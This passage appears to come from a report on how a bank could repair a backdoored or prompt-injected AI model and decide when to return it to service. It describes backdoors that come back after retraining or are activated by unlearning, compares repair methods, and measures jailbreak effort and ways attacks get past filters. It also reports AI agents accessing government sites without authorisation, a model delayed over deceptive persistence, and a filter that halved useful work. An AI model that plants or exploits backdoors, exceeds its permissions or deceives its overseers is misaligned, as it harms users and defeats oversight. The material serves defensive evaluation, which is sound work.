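Fu and Gao ran a similar test on language models in November 2026. Their basic repair finds the direction in which the trigger most changes the output of each part of the adapter, and removes that direction. They then trained the repaired model on five poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate for the 0.5-billion-weight model after each pass through these examples.

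| Starting model | Before | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Clean adapter, trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |
| Repaired, one direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Repaired, six directions removed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Repaired, six directions replaced | 0% | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |

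The basic repair had a perfect score on the original attack, but the backdoor fully returned after one pass. Pruning and several other published repairs gave similar results, with attack success rates of 92 to 100 percent after one pass. The backdoor can also be detected from the loss, which was already low during the first pass. This means that the model learned the attacker's answers much more easily than the clean base model did.

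After two passes, the clean base model had also learned the backdoor, so a tester who checked only then would have judged almost every repair a failure. The tester should first find out how much retraining a clean model can take without learning the behaviour, and use no more than that.

Removing six of the adapter's eight directions was enough to pass the test, but it may also have removed much of what the company trained the adapter to do. Deleting the whole adapter would also pass. Fu and Gao's preferred remedy fills the gaps with directions from a clean adapter, so it requires one that the engineers trust. The 25 percent in the table comes from only 12 prompts, and in a test with 50 prompts the figure was 43 percent, about the same as for the clean adapter. After three passes, the backdoor worked every time in all of these models.

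*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that reads both images and text. Two older repairs lost most of their effect after retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the paper's own method weakened much more slowly. The comparison includes no clean model, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor still returns faster than a clean model would learn it.

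Relearning is a direct danger if somebody will fine-tune the repaired model again on data an attacker can reach. Otherwise it is mainly a diagnostic test. Ordinary fine-tuning won't necessarily finish removing a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor designed to survive repeated updates, which remained more than 99 percent effective.

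### Backdoors that the repair missed or woke

The fresh trigger search is necessary because removing one backdoor doesn't reliably remove the rest. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted up to four backdoors in the same agent and trained away one known backdoor. Across the experiments, this also removed 52 of the 60 other backdoors, but eight remained.

A repair can activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attack that plants two sets of training examples, one that teaches the backdoor and another, the camouflage, that keeps the attack success rate low. If the developer later makes the model unlearn the camouflage examples, the backdoor becomes active. Deleting only some of an attacker's examples could therefore make the model more dangerous, and testing the model before the deletion would not reveal this risk.

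### Damage done by the repair

Removing a backdoor can weaken a model's safety training. Kim and colleagues found that, in the models they studied, the direction associated with a backdoor overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, deleting the backdoor's direction cut the attack success rate to 5.5 percent but raised the share of harmful answers to harmful requests by 14 percentage points. Their method, NEEDLE, which changes four refusal directions as little as possible, cut the attack success rate to 3 percent and raised the share of harmful answers by 6 points.

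An older method called CROW did worse. On average across six backdoors in the same Gemma model, it cut the attack success rate to 5 percent, but the model also lost 15 percent of its score on tests of ability and gave harmful answers 20 percentage points more often.

NEEDLE's results may not carry over to other settings. In Fu and Gao's experiments with adapters, a version of it left the original attack working 58 percent of the time. That version differs somewhat from the method Kim and colleagues tested, because it protects the adapter's main response to clean text instead of the refusal directions.

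A repair can stop an attack by damaging the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a pruning method reduced the success of a backdoor in a Qwen model because it had made the model's outputs worse in general. Testers should therefore check both that the harm has gone and that the repaired model answers correctly when the trigger is present.

A test for needless refusals should include harmless requests that resemble the attack. The bank's customers will sometimes ask whether an investment is a fraud, and a filter trained on the incident might block these questions. PIGuard shows how much a filter can reduce useful work, since the agent completed 39 percent of its tasks with the filter and 74 percent without it.

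### If the attacker always wins

The bank may learn nothing new from a failed test if a determined attacker will get through in the end. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives some support to this view, because the institute's testers broke every leading model they tried. A passed test doesn't prove much either. Nasr and colleagues point out that it can't show that a defence is robust, only that a serious attempt to break it failed.

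The tests can still measure how much effort an attack takes and whether the fix increased it. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Testers have to measure the effort for the harm in question, because Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours while getting other harmful content took ten minutes.

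A repair that forces an attacker to make more attempts is most useful when the defender can see them. Suppose an attacker needs about 13 tries against the bank's unrepaired assistant and 200 against the repaired one, and the bank suspends any account after 30 suspicious requests. Before the repair, the attacker could succeed with one account. Now the attacker needs about seven, which gives the bank several chances to notice. The repair helps much less if the attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the model.

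By this standard, some of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were better than others. Spotlighting raised the median number of queries on Gemini only from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46, and the true increase is larger because the median leaves out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded. PIGuard also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half, and whether the added protection is worth that loss is a separate decision.

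Repair can also make a backdoor harder to plant. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that attackers must plant more poisoned examples for a backdoor to survive repair, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. An attacker who can edit the weights directly mostly avoids this trade-off.

To compare the effort needed to break each model fairly, testers need the same time, tools and information for both. Nobody should attack the unrepaired model first and the repaired one second, because practice on the first would make the second look easier to break than it is. Assigning testers to the two models at random avoids this. Testers should also record how long they took, as the attacker did in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), where breaking a published defence took two and a half hours from first reading the code.

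## What must be shown before the model returns to service

After the tests, the bank knows which attacks failed against the repaired assistant and which still worked, and it has to decide whether customers can use the assistant again. Published guidance covers most of the preparation for this decision but contains no standard for how well a repaired model must withstand attack, so the bank has to set one.

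### What the guidance asks for

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers computer incidents of all kinds. Before a restored system goes online, it recommends fixing the root causes of the incident, checking the system for signs of compromise and verifying that the restoration worked. It also recommends checking backups before using them and searching every system the attacker might have reached. It separates these recommendations from weaker suggestions to "consider", such as appointing an incident lead. Organisations should declare the end of recovery based on criteria they have to write themselves.

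The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, tells engineers to try to reproduce the original attack and run red-team exercises. They should then restore the service in phases, monitor it more closely than usual and get leadership's approval at key stages. The framework mentions thresholds for performance and fairness without giving values, and for robustness it mentions only a test suite. Its sample table of responsibilities makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, but has no row for returning one to service.

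The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from the security non-profit OWASP, is meant for security staff who lack deep knowledge of AI. It recommends a full audit of the restored model's functions and behaviour, including its resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. If the model came from a supplier, the guide advises the customer to verify the new version's signature or checksum, compare its behaviour with a known baseline, and request a written closure statement on the repair and the remaining risk. The bank could ask its developer for such a statement. The guide's recovery sections don't give a pass mark either.

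In NIST's catalogue of attacks, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use an AI system, given what attackers can do. They warn that tests may underestimate an attacker with more time, resources or luck. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. A repair that only makes the fraudulent recommendation rarer would therefore leave the model open to attack. A standard of zero successful attacks is probably unachievable, and any other standard depends on how much harm one success could do. A company can tolerate more failures from an assistant that recommends films than from one that moves money.

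### Seven conditions

The table combines the guidance with what experiments on repaired models suggest. The guidance is voluntary, but legal duties to report incidents and preserve evidence apply separately.

| Condition | What the bank could show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports a cause | Replay results, with a grade for confidence | NIST recommends finding root causes; Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose the grading |
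| The entry point is closed | A new account can't add an unreviewed document, and new training data goes through checks | NIST |
| Other affected copies are found | A search of other stores, agent memories, backups and model copies | NIST for systems, OWASP for model files; inference for models fine-tuned from the poisoned one |
| The fix has passed its tests | Results for the exact version that customers will use | Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP; inference for the brief retraining test |
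| Somebody has estimated the remaining risk | A limit on the ordinary failure rate, and the effort an attacker needs | Inference |
| Monitoring and rollback are ready | Alerts for the trigger and its fragments, and a rehearsed switch to a clean version | Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP; inference for the fragments |
| One named person is responsible | A signed decision with reasons | Inference; the guides suggest an incident lead and leadership approval |

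The bank can return the assistant to service without knowing who uploaded the document, provided that nobody can repeat the attack in the same way.

A company may be unable to meet the first condition. If the developer refuses to share evidence about the fine-tuning data, the bank can't establish whether the model was poisoned. The bank could then replace the model, which OWASP lists as a recovery option, instead of keeping the assistant offline indefinitely. It would have to run the same tests on the replacement and still remove the planted document.

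The person responsible for approving the model's return to service should have the authority to refuse and preferably shouldn't be the engineer who built the fix. The signed decision should list the conditions the bank has not fully met and give its reasons for accepting the risk. It should also identify the model version, system prompt, tools and state of the retrieval store it covers. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, an evaluation measures weaknesses at a particular moment. If the developer updates the model the next day, the bank needs to repeat at least the quicker tests. The bank may not find out about the update unless the contract requires the developer to give notice.

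### What a clean test result means

Suppose the repaired assistant gives no harmful recommendation in 300 independent tests. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099

After 300 tests without a failure, the bank can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, 100,000 similar requests would produce about 1,000 failures. If one of the 300 tests had failed, the limit would be about 1.6 percent. When no tests fail, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so the bank would need about 300,000 clean tests to lower it to one failure in 100,000 requests.

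The tests also have to be independent. If the testers wrote ten prompts and made 30 slight rewordings of each, the rewordings of any one prompt may nearly always succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the 300 tests would provide only as much information as ten, and the upper limit would be about 26 percent.

Random testing is even less useful for finding a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts, the chance that a test with 3,000 random prompts contains it is

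1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 percent. Such a test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, even if the trigger worked every time. Three thousand clean results would support an upper limit of 0.1 percent, and for ordinary users that limit would be correct, since they would hardly ever set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker knows the trigger and can use it on the first attempt.

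Both calculations assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. This isn't true of attackers, because they look for prompts that make the model fail. A bank estimating its remaining risk therefore needs both the upper limit on failures in ordinary use and the effort an informed attacker needed in the adaptive tests, such as 200 attempts or seven hours. Averaging the two into a single score would hide the second result, because attacks may be a tiny share of all requests.

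### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't produced

A test that only counts failures does not record how close each prompt came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to estimate how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than were tested.

They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This can be far too small to observe by running the prompt a few times. For a specific harmful answer, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. The highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts, *n*, increases:

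−log(highest probability among n prompts) ≈ C × n^(−A)

The constants C and A come from fitting the formula to the most dangerous prompts in the test. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻¹² probability of causing harm and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁹ probability, so all 1,000 would look safe in an ordinary test. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9, and under the formula it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of a million prompts would therefore cause harm with a probability of about 10⁻³·⁸, or about once in 6,000 attempts.

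Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as were tested. If the developer gives the bank access to the model's probabilities, these forecasts would help the bank estimate how often the repaired assistant will fail in ordinary use at full scale.

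The forecast doesn't account for an attacker who chooses the prompts. It extends a trend among prompts of the same kind, but an adaptive attacker can switch to a different kind. A backdoor could also break the trend. If the model behaves perfectly until it receives an exact phrase, the elicitation probabilities of prompts without that phrase may not reveal what the model does when the phrase is present. I would therefore use the forecast alongside a trigger search and adaptive attacks, not as a substitute for either.

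### Grok's two failures

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

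These measures fit the stated cause, but the statement included no test results. The weakness also wasn't new. In February, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin had said that an employee added, without approval, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. If xAI tightened its review process after that incident, the new checks did not prevent the one in May.

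In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. This failure had a different cause, according to xAI's explanation of 12 July. An update to code upstream of the bot had brought into use outdated instructions that made Grok likely to echo extremist views in users' posts. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions, much like the deletion tests that investigators use on jailbreaks. It deleted the old code and restructured the system. The faulty update had been live for 16 hours, although in May xAI had promised constant monitoring.

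The July failure suggests that xAI had defined the entry point too narrowly. It doesn't prove that the May repair failed, because stopping employees from editing the prompt wouldn't necessarily stop other code from adding instructions. But in both cases unsuitable instructions reached the model's context, and a search for every route into that context might have found the old code. The bank could make the same mistake if it blocked the account that uploaded the planted document but left open a shared folder that feeds the same retrieval store.

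### OpenAI's pause and delay

OpenAI had to decide in September 2026 when it was safe to continue, which makes the case relevant here even though nobody had attacked its model. The company had disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, it then paused training of its most advanced models and said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The following week, on 28 September, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

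Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release altogether.

In the quoted statements, OpenAI doesn't say which safeguards it needed, what standard it had set or how far the model fell short. It may have had precise internal criteria, but an outsider couldn't judge from these statements alone whether it had met them. OpenAI could also become "confident" just by changing its mind. A bank under pressure to reopen a profitable service would have the same problem, so it has good reason to write down the pass marks before the test results arrive. For example, it could decide to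 keep the payment tool switched off if there is a single unauthorised transfer in testing.

### Returning in stages

A model can return to service in stages or with restrictions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a gradual return, and OWASP suggests isolating a model for limited use, with output filters and extra monitoring as temporary protection.

Removing tools is the most valuable restriction for an agent. Vassilev and colleagues describe designing a system on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output. The bank's assistant could therefore return without the payment tool, so that a successful attack could cause bad advice but not a transfer. Later the bank could allow small payments to accounts the customer has used before. The payment system has to enforce these limits, because a prompt injection might make the model ignore a limit that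 exists only in its instructions.

Restricting the number of users limits the damage from ordinary failures and provides more evidence. Suppose the bank is willing to risk about 30 harmful recommendations at each stage. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent, so the bank could open the assistant for 3,000 conversations. If those also produce no failures, the limit falls to about 0.1 percent, and the next stage could have 30,000 conversations.

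This calculation works only if somebody checks the conversations, since a customer who receives a fraudulent recommendation may not realise it. If reviewers read a random tenth of the 3,000 conversations, the bank has evidence from 300. Early users also need to resemble later ones, because bank employees who try the assistant for a week will probably ask different questions from customers worried about their savings.

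An early stage without incidents is weaker evidence about an attacker, who can wait. Someone who wants to steal money has little reason to use a backdoor while the payment tool is off. The bank should therefore repeat the adaptive tests with each tool switched on before returning that tool to the assistant, however well the previous stage went. Some attacks may also be possible only when two tools are available together, such as one that reads email and one that sends money.

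Before each stage, the bank should decide what would make it roll back. The responsible person needs to be able to switch off one tool or the whole assistant within minutes, and night staff should have permission to do the same. They also need to preserve the evidence before a rollback overwrites it.

### Who checks the evidence

The developer and the bank both have an incentive to conclude that the repair works, so review by somebody with no stake in reopening the service would help. The guides ask for little independent review. OWASP lists third-party certification among the ways to validate a supplier's model before deployment, but its recovery steps rely mainly on the company's own audit and the supplier's statement. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for approval from leadership, which may have the strongest interest in restoring the service.

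An outside reviewer who can only send questions to the assistant could repeat the original attack and try new ones, but couldn't retrain the model to test for a dormant backdoor or check whether the developer had removed all the poisoned examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that limited access limits what an investigator can conclude, and the same applies to a reviewer of a repair. A useful review would need the compromised, repaired and clean models, the training records, and the complete test results, including those from failed fixes.

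If the developer refuses, for commercial reasons, to hand over its weights, it could let the reviewer run tests on the developer's machines, under supervision, and take away only the results. The reviewer should choose the tests and keep some of the prompts secret until the fix is final, so that engineers can't train the model to pass the tests. If the developer won't allow even this, the person who signs the bank's decision should treat the developer's closure statement as an unverified claim and keep the payment tool switched off for longer.
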